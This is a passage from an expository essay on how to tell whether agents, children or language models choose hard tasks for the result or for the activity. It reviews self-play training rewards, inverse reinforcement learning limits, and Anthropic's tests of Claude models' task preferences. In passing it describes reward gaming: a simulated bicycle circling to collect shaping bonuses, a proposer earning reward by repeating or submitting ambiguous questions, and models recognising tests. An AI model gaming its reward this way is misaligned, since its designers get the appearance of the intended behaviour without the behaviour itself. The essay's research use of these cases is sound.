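| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

(In the first row, *R-Zero* would give 0.25 only if the other seven answers were all different.)

Liu and colleagues tried all three rewards in their own system, along with a fourth that gave 1 for any problem the solver sometimes but not always solved. The untrained model averaged 35.8 on a set of mathematics and reasoning tests. It reached 40.7 with the *Absolute Zero* reward, 41.4 with the fourth, 43.6 with the *R-Zero* reward and 44.9 with their own. Rewarding problems the solver gets right about half the time seems to train it better than rewarding problems it nearly always fails. The gap between the top two rewards is less convincing. Liu and colleagues say the variance captures the full spread of the solver's answers, but when answers are marked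 only right or wrong, the variance depends only on the share that are right. If both rewards used that share, they would rank every problem in the same order and differ only in how steeply they fall as the share moves away from half.

### What the proposers did

Huang and colleagues' proposer did learn to write harder questions. The first-round solver correctly answered 59 per cent of the first round's questions, 53 per cent of the second's and 47 per cent of the third's. Luck alone would seldom produce a fall that large with 200 questions per round. The original untrained model showed no clear trend, scoring 48, 52.5 and 44 per cent.

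Difficulty changed less for the solver being trained. The solvers from the three rounds scored 59, 51.5 and 50.5 per cent on their own round's questions. This is partly by design, because Huang and colleagues kept only questions on which three to seven of the ten answers agreed. But the scores show that a proposer can keep making questions harder while the solver being trained still gets about half of them right.

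Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with a solver they held fixed. The solver's success rate fell from 55 to 35 per cent as the proposer trained. Early in training, the proposer generated a question from a passage about the solar system about the diameter of the Moon, which the passage stated. Later it used the same passage to generate a question about how far a planet would have to be from its star for an alien moon to cause perfect eclipses.

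Over three rounds of training, *R-Zero* raised a small model's average mathematics score from 42.6 to 49.1. With an untrained proposer, the score reached only 45.0, so much of the gain came from rewarding difficulty. In the fourth round the score dropped to 46.5. One likely cause is that the training answers became less accurate. Huang and colleagues checked them against a stronger model and found that the share that were correct had fallen from 79 to 63 per cent by the third round.

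Noise is a danger here too. The solver would wrongly predict a random digit nine times in ten, so the *Absolute Zero* proposer would earn about 0.9 for writing a program that returned one. Zhao and colleagues run each program twice and reject it if the outputs differ, mainly to keep answers easy to check. A random-digit program still passes this check one time in ten, and a fixed calculation passes even if it is too intricate for the solver to follow. The *R-Zero* reward is more vulnerable to noise because it measures agreement instead of correctness. An ambiguous question that splits the solver's answers five to five earns the full reward and passes the filter, even if it has no right answer.

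Later systems mostly keep the even split and add to it. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) reuses the *R-Zero* reward in a system that first diagnoses what the solver needs to practise. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a bonus for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies the method to agents that search for information, and *LongZero* (2026) lists extensions to games and other agents. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), the solver's accuracy drops sharply with each new batch of questions, then recovers as the solver trains on them.

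A proposer's reward can rise without the proposer getting better at choosing difficulty. In *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), the proposer's reward climbed steadily in the first round, while the part that depended on the solver's accuracy stayed flat. Nearly all the early gain came from learning to write questions in a usable format, as the share of unusable responses fell from 30 to 17 per cent. In all three rounds, the problems stayed within the range of difficulty the designers wanted.

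### Rewards that lead to the same choice

The robot with the intermediate-success reward and the robot with the learning-progress reward both choose the improving box, so a single choice can't tell them apart. Adding a flat prize for every success wouldn't help much, because both would stay with the improving box while the prize was small and move to the mastered box once it was large enough. The prize would, however, distinguish the prediction-error robot from the other two. Its total reward is (1 − *p*) + *Vp*, where *V* is the value of the prize, so it jumps straight from the noise box to the mastered box when *V* passes 1. This jump is similar to the behavior of the player who stands far from the peg out of fear and goes right up to it for a tiny prize.

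An experimenter could tell the first two robots apart by offering them a medium-difficulty task that nobody can learn, such as a noise box with two colours. The intermediate-success robot should stay with it indefinitely. The learning-progress robot should stop choosing it after enough tries to distinguish luck from progress. The test requires many choices, and it works only if the trained agent pursues the reward its designer wrote.

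The *R-Zero* proposer never attempts its own questions, so it can't value the activity of solving them. It is outcome-seeking, and the outcome is a question of a certain difficulty. If it were given a finished question that split the solver's answers evenly, it would earn the same reward for submitting that question as for writing one. It could also earn that reward by submitting the same question repeatedly, so Huang and colleagues subtract a penalty for repetition. When they removed the penalty, the solver's mathematics score fell by about three points.

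In *Absolute Zero*, one model both writes problems and solves them. For a problem it solves with probability *p*, it earns 1 − *p* for setting the problem and an average of *p* for solving it. If it were trained on the sum of these rewards, it would have no reason to prefer any difficulty among solvable problems, because the sum would always average 1. It learns to set hard problems only because the training procedure scores the two roles separately. An observer who knew only that the model kept setting itself hard problems might well conclude that it liked being challenged.

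A learning-progress agent is closer to the mountaineer. It should refuse someone else's offer to light the lamp in the colour it had named, because it would learn nothing from that. In this sense it is process-seeking about the lamp. But if it measures progress only by comparing its performance before and after, it is outcome-seeking about its own skill. Like the runner who would swap marathons for a pill, it should then accept a software update that raises its success at the improving box from 0.6 to 0.95 overnight.

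## Can an agent that wants only the result still choose hard tasks?

An agent can choose hard tasks without enjoying them, even when the prize is the same at every difficulty. It may be practising for a bigger prize later, finding out how good it is, trying to impress somebody or overestimating its chances. The harder setting may also have almost no downside for it. An experimenter can test each of these explanations by changing one feature of the choice. Some doubt remains however many choices the experimenter observes, because different values can produce the same behaviour.

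### Practising for a later prize

Suppose a child takes no pleasure in ring-toss. Today she plays a round for a sticker worth 1 to her, and tomorrow she will compete for a toy worth 5. She would win the sticker 90% of the time from the near line and 40% of the time from the far line. But throwing from the far line today is better practice, and raises her chance of winning the toy from 30% to 60%.

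| Today's line | Average from the sticker | Average from the toy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Far | 0.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |

She should stand at the far line, although this more than halves her chance of the sticker. The same is true for any toy worth more than about 1.67, because the extra 0.3 chance of winning it is then worth more than the 0.5 she loses today.

An experimenter can rule out practice by offering a final round with nothing after it. Without the toy, this child should move to the near line, which is worth 0.9 to her, while the far line is worth 0.4. A child who enjoys throwing, with *A* = 1 in the ring-toss model, should stay at the far line, because it is worth 0.4 + 0.96 = 1.36 to her and the near line is worth 0.9 + 0.36 = 1.26. The final prize has to be small, though, because she would also move to the near line for a sticker worth 2. Both children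 also have to believe that the round is the last and that skill at ring-toss won't be useful to them at home.

Children do choose hard practice to win a later prize. In *Children Strategically Decide What to Practice* (Serko, Leonard and Ruggeri, 2025), 115 children aged 4 to 8 and 31 adults saw two games of guessing partly hidden pictures. In the easy game, most pictures were 80 per cent visible, and children usually guessed three out of four. In the hard game, pictures were only 20 per cent visible, and children seldom guessed any. The experimenter then announced a test on the easy game, the hard game or one picked at random, and let each person choose one game to practise first. In the test, children won a sticker for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer.

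In a second experiment, 75 children aged 4 and 5 built towers from ordinary or oddly shaped blocks. The table shows how many people chose to practise the harder game.

| Test to come | Pictures, ages 4 to 8 | Pictures, adults | Towers, ages 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy game | 39% | 26% | 20% |
| Hard game | 71% | 71% | 72% |
| Picked at random | 68% | 81% | 68% |

Practising the hard game makes sense before a random test because people already do fairly well at the easy one. As in Ten and colleagues' experiment, an observer could mistake test preparation for a love of challenge, but here the share choosing the hard game depended heavily on which test was coming. The first row, where the test was easy, comes closest to a round with nothing later to prepare for, since practising the hard game didn't help with that test. Some people who still chose the hard game may have wanted a challenge,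 while others may have thought they needed no more practice at the easy one.

The youngest children were less consistent. In the picture game, 4- and 5-year-olds chose the more useful practice only slightly more often than chance. They did better with the towers, but Serko and colleagues had made that task simpler and excluded children who didn't understand it. In the picture game, the experimenter reminded people which game they had been "not very good" at, which may have nudged some of them towards that game.

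### Planning to become more skilled

An agent can go on improving for a long time without being rewarded for improvement. Xiang and Gershman (2025), in *Modeling intrinsic motivation as reflective planning*, show this with a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states, choosing an action in each and receiving a reward. In their "reflective" version, the state includes the agent's own skill, *c*. The agent chooses how much effort to make, *e*, from 0 to 1, and a task of level *L*, measured on the same scale as skill. With their settings,

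chance of success = 1/(1 + exp(−2(*ce* − *L*))),

reward = *L* × chance of success − 0.2*e*,

gain in skill = 2*e* × exp(−(*c* − *L*)²/2).

An agent with a skill of 10 that makes a full effort succeeds 95 per cent of the time at level 8.5, where it earns 7.9 on average and gains 0.65 in skill. At level 9.5 it succeeds only 73 per cent of the time and earns 6.7 on average, but gains 1.77 in skill. The harder task earns about 1.2 less now, but the extra skill adds roughly 1 to the reward on every later turn. The agent values each turn's reward at nine tenths of the previous turn's, so those later gains are worth about 9 now, and it should choose the harder task.

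In simulations of 50 turns, an agent that planned this way kept improving. An agent that considered only the current turn improved less, and one that believed its skill would never change hardly improved.

However, the reward here is a scaled prize, because success at a higher level earns a larger reward. If every level gave the same reward, an agent with a skill of 10 could win almost every time at the lowest level and would have no reason to improve. The model therefore explains why an outcome-seeker would build skill when harder tasks will bring larger rewards later, but not why it would keep choosing hard tasks for a flat prize.

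Xiang and Gershman also compared their planner with an agent that received an intrinsic reward for gaining skill. Both could win a prize of 100, but only at or above a certain level. The planner stopped improving once it could win the prize, while the other agent kept improving. An experimenter could test people the same way, by watching whether they keep choosing harder tasks once they can reliably win. In support, Xiang and Gershman cite a field experiment in which students who received a one-time award for perfect attendance went to school less the following month, though the resemblance is loose because attendance is hardly a skill.

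In Dahmani and colleagues' video-game study, the game ended as soon as a child won the sticker. Another round after that would have shown whether any of the children wanted to try the extra-hard level for fun. Adults chose the extra-hard level of a different game about 15 per cent of the time, compared with under 4 per cent for the children. But the adults received course credit whether or not they won, and they found their game easier, so the comparison is weak evidence of who likes a challenge.

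### Finding out how good you are

Someone who wants to know their own ability should choose the task that reveals most about it. Trope and Brickman (1975), in *Difficulty and diagnosticity as determinants of choice among tasks*, used Bayes's theorem to work out what people should conclude about their ability from succeeding or failing. A task is diagnostic if skilled and unskilled people succeed at it at very different rates. If an easy or hard task is more diagnostic than a moderate one, people who mainly want this information should prefer it.

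Suppose a child thinks she is equally likely to be a good or a poor thrower. She can make one throw, from any of three lines. The hit rates are invented.

| Line | Good throwers hit | Poor throwers hit | Chance she is good, after a hit | Chance she is good, after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 95% | 45% | 68% | 8% |
| Middle | 55% | 45% | 55% | 45% |
| Far | 40% | 0% | 100% | 38% |

She has an even chance of success from the middle line, but she would learn almost nothing about herself by throwing from there. If she wants to learn about herself, she should choose one of the other two lines, which are about equally informative on average. A child who enjoys an even challenge should choose the middle line. In most real games, though, the middle task is probably the most informative, since nearly everyone passes the easiest and fails the hardest. Both children would then choose it,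 and an observer couldn't tell them apart.

A child who wants this information is seeking an outcome, which is knowledge about herself. She should lose interest if she can get that knowledge some other way, so an experimenter could let her make a long series of throws from each line and show her the results before she chooses. This is a better control than offering her two tasks with the same chance of success, one depending mostly on skill and the other mostly on luck, because a child who wants the information and a child who enjoys using a skill would both prefer the skill task.

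People don't always want accurate information. *Self enhancement self assessment and self evaluative task choice* describes an experiment in which people chose among four forms of a cognitive test that differed in what the result would reveal. The researchers predicted that people with low self-esteem who tend to protect themselves would choose the most flattering form, and that others would choose the most informative. At ring-toss, the flattering choice is the far line, where a hit shows that a child is good and a miss barely counts against her, so she might choose it because she dreads bad news.

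Even toddlers may want to know what they can do. In *Are two-year-olds intrinsically motivated to explore their own competence?*, Fascendini, Zhao and Vélez (2025) gave 49 two-year-olds pairs of toys, such as a lock with a key and a game of moving pompoms with a spoon. With one toy, parent and child took turns, so the child found out whether they could work it alone. With the other, the parent guided the child's hand. The children could then play by themselves, and in 62 per cent of trials (95 per cent confidence interval 54 to 70 per cent) they went first to the toy they had used with help.

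The toddlers who went first to the toy they had used alone hadn't done significantly better with it, which suggests the others weren't just avoiding a toy that had frustrated them. They may simply have wanted a first turn alone with the toy they had used with help, which is harder to rule out. To test this, Fascendini and colleagues began an experiment with toys of different difficulty, expecting toddlers to care less about proving they could do something easy, such as shaking a rattle. In a pilot with 11 toddlers, the children went first to the toy they had used with help in 60 per cent of trials with easy toys and 82 per cent with medium and hard ones. In a group that small, two or three children could account for the difference.

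### Impressing somebody

Fascendini and colleagues note that as children grow older they also learn to manage what other people think of their abilities. Choosing a hard task in front of an adult is one way to do that. In the ring-toss model, suppose the audience's admiration for a win is worth *R* times the difficulty. The child's average total is then

*V*(1 − *d*) + *Rd*(1 − *d*).

If *R* = 4*A*, this is the same as the total for a child who gets no admiration but enjoys throwing and doesn't mind the effort. With a sticker worth 1 and *R* = 4, a child who wants admiration should stand at a difficulty of 0.375. As the sticker becomes more valuable, she should move closer by the same amount as the child who enjoys throwing. She should turn down a free sticker, like the climber who wanted to be able to boast.

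Neither a bigger prize nor a completion offer can therefore tell the two children apart, but hiding the throwing distance from the experimenter might. If the experimenter sees only whether the ring landed, the child who wants admiration should move up to the peg. This works only if she believes that nobody can see where she stands, which is particularly hard to ensure with AI models that can sometimes recognise a test. A child who wants to prove something to herself may also stay at the far line even when nobody is watching.

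### Misjudging the difficulty

Somebody who wants only the prize may choose a hard setting because they mistake it for an easy one. Dahmani and colleagues cite research in which children under seven overestimated how well they would do. In Serko and colleagues' tower experiment, 14 children couldn't correctly say which blocks were easier to stack right after building both towers, and six of them still couldn't after building the towers again.

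An experimenter can control for mistaken expectations by letting the agent try every setting first, then asking how often it expects to succeed at each. Ten throws from each line would expose a large mistake. A child who believes she hits nine in ten, but really hits five in ten, has about a 1 per cent chance of landing nine or more. Small mistakes are much harder to detect, since it would take about 200 throws from each line to tell a hit rate of 0.9 reliably from one of 0.8. An outcome-seeker also has less reason to correct small mistakes, because they lower its success rate only slightly.

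If a child stays at the far line after seeing her own results, overconfidence probably doesn't explain her choice. If she moves closer, she may have wanted the prize from the start, or she may have satisfied her curiosity about her aim. Asking her before the practice throws what she expects to happen would help separate these possibilities.

### When hard tasks cost nothing

People usually have some reason to avoid extra work even when they are certain to succeed, but a computer program may not. If a program can add up two numbers or two thousand with almost no risk of error, and the longer sum has no drawback for it, then it has hardly any reason to choose the shorter one. Neither task is difficult for that program, though a human observer may think it chose the difficult one.

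Suppose the agent succeeds 999 times in 1,000 at the easier setting and 998 times at the harder one. For a prize worth 1, choosing the harder setting lowers its expected winnings by only 0.001, so a very slight leaning towards longer sums, or towards the second item in a list, could determine which it chooses. Serko and colleagues' participants were in a similar position during practice, which did not itself win or lose them stickers.

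An experimenter should therefore measure the agent's own failure rate at each setting and use settings where those rates differ substantially. The experimenter could also charge a small fee for the harder setting. An agent that chose it only because it was free should switch to the easier one, while an agent that values the activity should be willing to pay something.

### When an agent that loves the activity chooses the easy version

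Observers can also make the opposite mistake. Somebody who knits the same plain scarf every evening may love knitting and have no wish to attempt a harder pattern. They may enjoy the smooth, familiar movement, or being able to do it without thinking. In the ring-toss model, this amounts to replacing the activity curve with one that is highest at the peg, such as *B*(1 − *d*). The total becomes

(*V* + *B*)(1 − *d*) − *kd*,

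which is greatest at zero difficulty whatever the prize is worth. Someone like this looks exactly like an outcome-seeker who wants the prize a little more.

The picture-guessing game may contain an example. Before a test on the hard game, 29 per cent of the children practised the easy one. They could guess most of its pictures, but practising it did little to help them win stickers. Serko and colleagues suggest that some younger children may have chosen for fun rather than for the test. Others may have forgotten which test was coming.

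A completion offer still works as a test here, since the knitter should turn down a finished scarf. An experimenter could also check whether the knitter keeps knitting after making all the scarves anyone needs.

A sailor who loves sailing may stay in calm water because capsizing is dangerous. The danger acts as an extra penalty of *H* for each failure, or *Hd* on average at difficulty *d*, so it lowers the best difficulty just as effort does. Controlling for danger requires a different test, such as having a rescue boat stand by. If the sailor then heads for rougher water, the danger was holding them back, but a sailor who stays in calm water may simply like it.

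### Different rewards, the same best plan

Each of these controls rules out one explanation. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who try to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, have asked how uncertain the reward would remain even with unlimited observations of an agent that planned perfectly.

Part of the answer comes from a method for training programs faster. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a bicycle-riding program that loses 1 point per move and gets 100 for reaching a goal. To help it learn, a builder might add 3 points for every move in the right direction. The program then gains 2 points by moving forward and loses only 1 by moving back, so its best plan is to circle forever. Klassen quotes a 1998 report of this happening with a simulated bicycle, which circled its starting point because the builders rewarded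 it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids the problem. The builder gives every state *s* a number, Φ(*s*), called its potential. When the agent moves from *s* to a new state *s*′, the builder adds

*F* = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

to its reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much the agent values a reward one step later. With γ = 1, a bicycle that gains 3 points by moving forward loses 3 by moving back, so circling earns nothing extra.

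Over a whole journey, the potential that the agent gains on entering each state cancels out when it leaves. If the final state has a potential of zero, the bonuses always add up to −Φ(start). Every plan from that starting point therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best plan stays the best. Ng and colleagues also showed that this is the only kind of bonus guaranteed to preserve the best plan unless we know more about the environment.

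The theorem means that an observer can't tell from an agent's best plan which of these bonuses it receives. Suppose a climber can stop at a hut halfway up a mountain. In the first column below, the climber gets a reward only for reaching the summit. The second column adds a bonus based on a potential of 10 at the hut and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 1.

| Move | Reward for the summit only | Reward with the bonus |
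|---|---|---|
| Base to hut | 0 | 10 |
| Hut to summit | 10 | 0 |
| Giving up at the hut | 0 | −10 |
| Helicopter from base to summit | 10 | 10 |

The climber earns all of the second reward in the lower half of the climb but still goes on to the summit, because giving up at the hut would mean losing 10. Someone watching therefore couldn't tell which reward the climber had.

Watching the climber learn the route may not help either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a broad class of learners, a learner that receives these bonuses behaves just like one that receives none but starts with different estimates of what each move is worth. A climber who hurries to the hut may get a bonus for reaching it, or may have started with a high estimate of what going there is worth.

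Despite the theorem, a completion offer can still distinguish outcome-seeking from process-seeking agents. With either reward in the table, the helicopter and the climb are both worth 10. A mountaineer who also gets 4 from each half of the climb, and never has to give it back, gets 18 on foot and 10 by air. No potential can create this gap, because a potential adds the same amount to every route from the base to the summit. The theorem does mean that an agent's choices don't reveal when the reward comes along the way, so a planner that practises for a future prize can look like one that enjoys the practice.

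### Value in the throw or value in the hit

A second kind of ambiguity matters more for choices of difficulty. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward can't be detected from various kinds of data. One of these changes, called *S*′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

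Suppose two children each hit nine throws in ten from the near line and five in ten from the far line. The first cares only about hits. She values a near hit at 1 and a far hit at 2, perhaps because people admire far hits more. The second values any near throw at 0.9 and any far throw at 1, whether or not it hits.

| | Near line | Far line, hitting 5 in 10 | Far line, hitting 2 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
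| Values only the hit | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Values only the throw | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the original game, each choice is worth as much to one child as to the other. One child is outcome-seeking about hits and the other is process-seeking, but they should pick the same line and make the same mistakes equally often. An observer therefore can't tell them apart by watching more of the same game.

Changing the game can tell the two children apart. If the experimenter swaps the peg for a thinner one, so that far throws hit only twice in ten, the first child should move to the near line and the second should stay. An observer who had watched only the original game couldn't have predicted this. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the odds change, a reward that fits the original behaviour perfectly may predict almost any behaviour in the new situation.

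This control assumes that each child's reward for a given throw and result stays the same when the odds change. The ring-toss model violates that assumption because its activity curve makes enjoyment depend on the odds. A child who loves an even contest might also leave the far line when it becomes nearly hopeless. Changing the odds therefore works well as a test for children who enjoy the movement of throwing, but less well for those who enjoy the suspense.

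The kind of data matters too. If a child always picks the better option, her choices show which line she prefers but not by how much. If she makes random mistakes in a known pattern, more often when two options are close in value, then how often she picks each one shows how much more she values the better one. Asking an agent to compare particular events can reveal even more. Given a choice between a far throw that misses and a near throw that hits, the first child should prefer the hit and the second the miss. Skalse and colleagues show that an observer could work out the reward for everything that can happen from unlimited comparisons between stretches of behaviour of any length, including a single move or none at all. If the comparisons covered only whole episodes from the start, the observer still couldn't determine some potential-based bonuses. Both results depend heavily on the mistakes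 following an exact pattern, and real people's mistakes seldom follow one perfectly.

### What a final round reveals

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) counted how many degrees of freedom remain in an agent's rewards once its choices are known. They assumed the agent chooses somewhat at random, favouring better options to a known degree. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions in each, the observer has 40 rewards to find. The probabilities of the four actions in a state must add up to 1, so each state supplies only three independent numbers. The observer therefore has 30 numbers from which to work out 40 rewards, which leaves 10 degrees of freedom.

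Those 10 unknowns are the values of the states, meaning how much reward the agent expects from each one onwards. If *v*(*s*) is the value of state *s* and π(*a*|*s*) is the probability of choosing action *a* there, the reward must be

*f*(*s*, *a*) = λ log π(*a*|*s*) + *v*(*s*) − γ × (average *v* of the next state),

where λ measures how random the choices are. Any set of values gives a reward that fits the behaviour. The difficulty, as Cao and colleagues put it, is to separate immediate rewards from future ones.

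They prove that watching the same agent with two different discount factors is enough to recover its rewards, except for a constant added to every reward. A final round works like a discount factor of zero because no later rewards remain. The last term of the formula disappears, and the agent's choices directly show how the immediate rewards differ.

Suppose λ = 1 for the child who was practising for the toy. Before the contest, the far line is worth 1 more to her than the near line, so she should choose it 73 per cent of the time. In a final round for the sticker alone, the far line is worth 0.5 less than the near line, so she should choose it only 38 per cent of the time. An observer can convert both percentages back into differences in value and find that the far line's relative value fell by 1.5 when there was nothing left to practise for. This equals the value of the practice, which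 added 0.3 to her chance of winning a toy worth 5.

### More environments, or one more assumption

Other results depend on watching the agent in more than one environment. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of uncertainty about the agent's rewards. One is superficial, because doubling all the rewards or adding 1 to each doesn't change what the agent should do. The other is that the observer has seen too few environments. An observer who can choose the environments freely can remove the second kind, and the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

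*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that observing agents with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the reward. Observing one agent can also be enough if its environment changes and it adapts. The paper also gives a case where the method fails because the environment contains variables that the agent's actions don't affect.

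When researchers can't change the environment, they add an assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) covers a broad class of such assumptions, including that the observer already knows the reward of one "anchor" action. In a test of difficulty, the anchor could be sitting out a round, if the observer assumes this is worth nothing to the agent. But a bored child may dislike sitting out, which would make the estimates for every other choice wrong too.

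*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a version of the original limit for environments with infinitely many states and actions. There too, behaviour in a single environment doesn't determine the potential-based bonuses or the rewards for anything that never happens. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this limit doesn't come from the method of estimation, so a better algorithm won't remove it.

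### When the observer doesn't know how the agent plans

All these methods assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward *R* and a planner *p*, where the planner is any rule that converts a reward into behaviour. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward.

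The proof is very short, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the observed behaviour. Suppose a child throws from the far line when there is no prize and from the near line when there is a large one. At least four pairs fit:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Hard throws, and stickers even more | Picks what she values most |
| Avoiding hard throws, and avoiding stickers even more | Picks what she values least |
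| Nothing | Follows a fixed rule: far without a prize, near with one |
| Making exactly these choices, for their own sake | Picks whatever is rewarding at once |

The first is the natural reading, and the second reverses both her values and her way of choosing. The difficulty shift can't tell these pairs apart, and neither can a final round or a completion offer. We can add whatever she does next to the fixed rule in the third row, so observing her in more environments doesn't help either.

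A preference for simple explanations would not reliably pick out the first pair. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce each pair. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes hardly any extra code, so the second pair is about as simple as the first. The third needs little beyond a description of the behaviour. A realistic account of a person, with all their biases, would probably take much more code, so a preference for simplicity could lead an observer away from it. This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. Their proofs also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.

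People nevertheless judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. A test of difficulty can work with fairly modest assumptions. If we assume that an agent usually picks what it values more, and doesn't pursue its own choices as an end in themselves, we can rule out the last three pairs. We also have to assume that it chooses in the same way with and without a prize. Otherwise a child might move to the near line because the prize made her nervous, even though she valued the game as much as before.

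## What do language models choose when offered easy and hard tasks?

The difficulty that language models choose varies by model and depends on what the experimenter counts as hard. Recent Claude models mostly prefer tasks of medium difficulty, though some lean towards the hardest tasks and others towards the easiest. In a game where five models set their own goals, two mostly repeated a goal they had already mastered. Researchers have also promised models rewards for success, but not in a way that measures whether the rewards change the difficulty of the tasks they choose.

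### Rating tasks like chess players

In May 2025, Anthropic tested which tasks its model Claude Opus 4 preferred. It showed the model pairs of tasks, each easy, medium or hard, and told it to complete the one it preferred. Over 75 rounds, Anthropic turned these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

An Elo rating predicts how often one option will beat another. In the usual chess version, option A should beat option B with probability

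1 / (1 + 10^((*R*B − *R*A)/400)),

where *R*A and *R*B are their ratings. A task rated 200 points above another should win about 76 per cent of the time. If it wins, it gains a few points. If it loses, it drops by about three times as many, because the loss was more surprising.

Claude Opus 4 had a weak preference for easier tasks and a much stronger aversion to harmful ones. The options included instructions such as "Do nothing", and 87.2 per cent of the harmful tasks rated below the average for these instructions, compared with 7.9 per cent of the tasks with a positive impact. Doing nothing serves as a baseline, like the anchor action in inverse reinforcement learning. The model preferred most harmless tasks to doing nothing, but a model that valued only being useful would show the same preference as one that valued the work itself.

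In April 2026 Anthropic ran a larger version with Claude Mythos Preview and 3,600 tasks. Of these, 3,170 resembled everyday requests such as coding and writing, and the other 430 were mostly harmful or gave the model unusual freedom. The test was a 50-round Swiss tournament, which pairs tasks with similar records in each round. The model made about 90,000 choices, out of nearly 6.5 million possible pairs. The ratings therefore rely on the model usually preferring A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C.

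A separate language model scored each task's difficulty from 0 (looking up a one-word answer) to 10 (research-level work). The link between this score and a task's rating seemed stronger in more capable models and was strongest in Mythos Preview.

### Hard, or just interesting?

The difficulty score correlated strongly with the scores for novelty (0.76) and complexity (0.83), so a model's ratings could correlate with difficulty even if difficulty itself made no difference to the model. For example, if a model cared only about complexity and its ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with complexity, they would also have a correlation of about 0.42 (0.5 × 0.83) with difficulty.

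Anthropic interprets the result as "a preference for substantive tasks over trivial ones", and its follow-up experiments support this. Mythos Preview gave high ratings to tasks that involved inventing a language, and equally high ratings to inventing new musical, mathematical or ecological systems. It rated a request for a simple vocabulary list far lower.

It is hard to say what would count as failing at these tasks. A model can invent a grammar for an imaginary people well or badly, but unlike in a ring toss, no clear line separates success from failure. Choosing that task over a vocabulary list is more like choosing chess over noughts and crosses than like throwing the ring from farther away.

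A difficulty score from 0 to 10 doesn't account for the ability of the model doing the task. Suppose two models both prefer tasks that they fail three times in ten. For the weaker model, those tasks might score 4, and for the stronger one, 8. The stronger model would then seem to like difficulty more, although both prefer the same chance of failure.

### Changing only the difficulty

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, describes a better-controlled test. (A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model.) Anthropic generated families of tasks that differed only in one quality, such as difficulty, and measured how often the model chose each version over tasks from a fixed reference set.

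Every model's preference for tasks rose with difficulty at first and then fell. Mythos 5 had the strongest preference for hard tasks, slightly stronger than Mythos Preview's, but its preference also fell at the highest difficulty.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports the same shape but a different balance between the two ends. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, does too.

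| Model | Date of result | Preference about difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | Weakly preferred easier tasks |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Rated tasks with higher difficulty scores more highly |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Clearly preferred the hardest versions to the easiest |
| Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | Preferred the easiest versions to the hardest |
| Opus 5 | July 2026 | No clear preference between the hardest and the easiest |
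| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Slightly preferred harder tasks, but liked the hardest less than Mythos 5 did |

The results from June onwards come from the better-controlled test, and they are somewhat at odds with the idea that more capable models prefer harder tasks. Mythos 5.1 does better than Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's tests of ability, but its preference for harder tasks is less clear.

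Anthropic sums up each model's preference as a slope, the average change in how often the model picks a task as the task gets harder. This average can obscure an inverted U, in which the model picks tasks of middling difficulty most often. If a model picks the easiest, middle and hardest versions 40, 60 and 40 per cent of the time, its slope is zero, the same as for a model that picks all three equally often. Opus 5 can therefore have a favourite difficulty without an overall preference for easier or harder tasks.

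In the ring-toss model, we expect an inverted U from a process-seeking agent with no prize to win. But an outcome-seeking agent would produce the same curve if harder tasks led to more valuable results. A proof is usually worth more to the person who asked for it than a corrected spelling, so usefulness could act as a prize that grows with difficulty. Anthropic tried to keep the benefit of each task constant within a family, but it's hard to make a question harder without also making the answer more valuable.

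Anthropic didn't offer the models any reward for success in these tests, so the results show what difficulty each model chooses without one, but not whether a reward would change that choice.

### Doing a task, or having it done

Some of Anthropic's changes to the wording come closer to separating a preference for results from a preference for activities. In one version, Anthropic told Mythos Preview that both tasks were in a shared queue and that other agents would complete whichever one it left. This is like a completion offer for the task it doesn't choose. A model that cared only about the tasks getting done would have little reason to prefer either, unless it expected to do one of them better than the other agents would.

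Mythos Preview's ratings changed fairly little when the question was worded differently. Anthropic tried the shared queue, a casual version of the question, and versions that asked which task seemed most enjoyable or engaging. The ratings from each version correlated with those from the standard wording at between 0.73 and 0.89.

The exception was a wording that asked which task seemed most helpful. Its ratings had a correlation of only 0.48 with the model's ordinary preferences. If both sets of ratings are roughly bell-shaped, they put a random pair of tasks in the same order about 66 per cent of the time, compared with 76 to 85 per cent for the other wordings.

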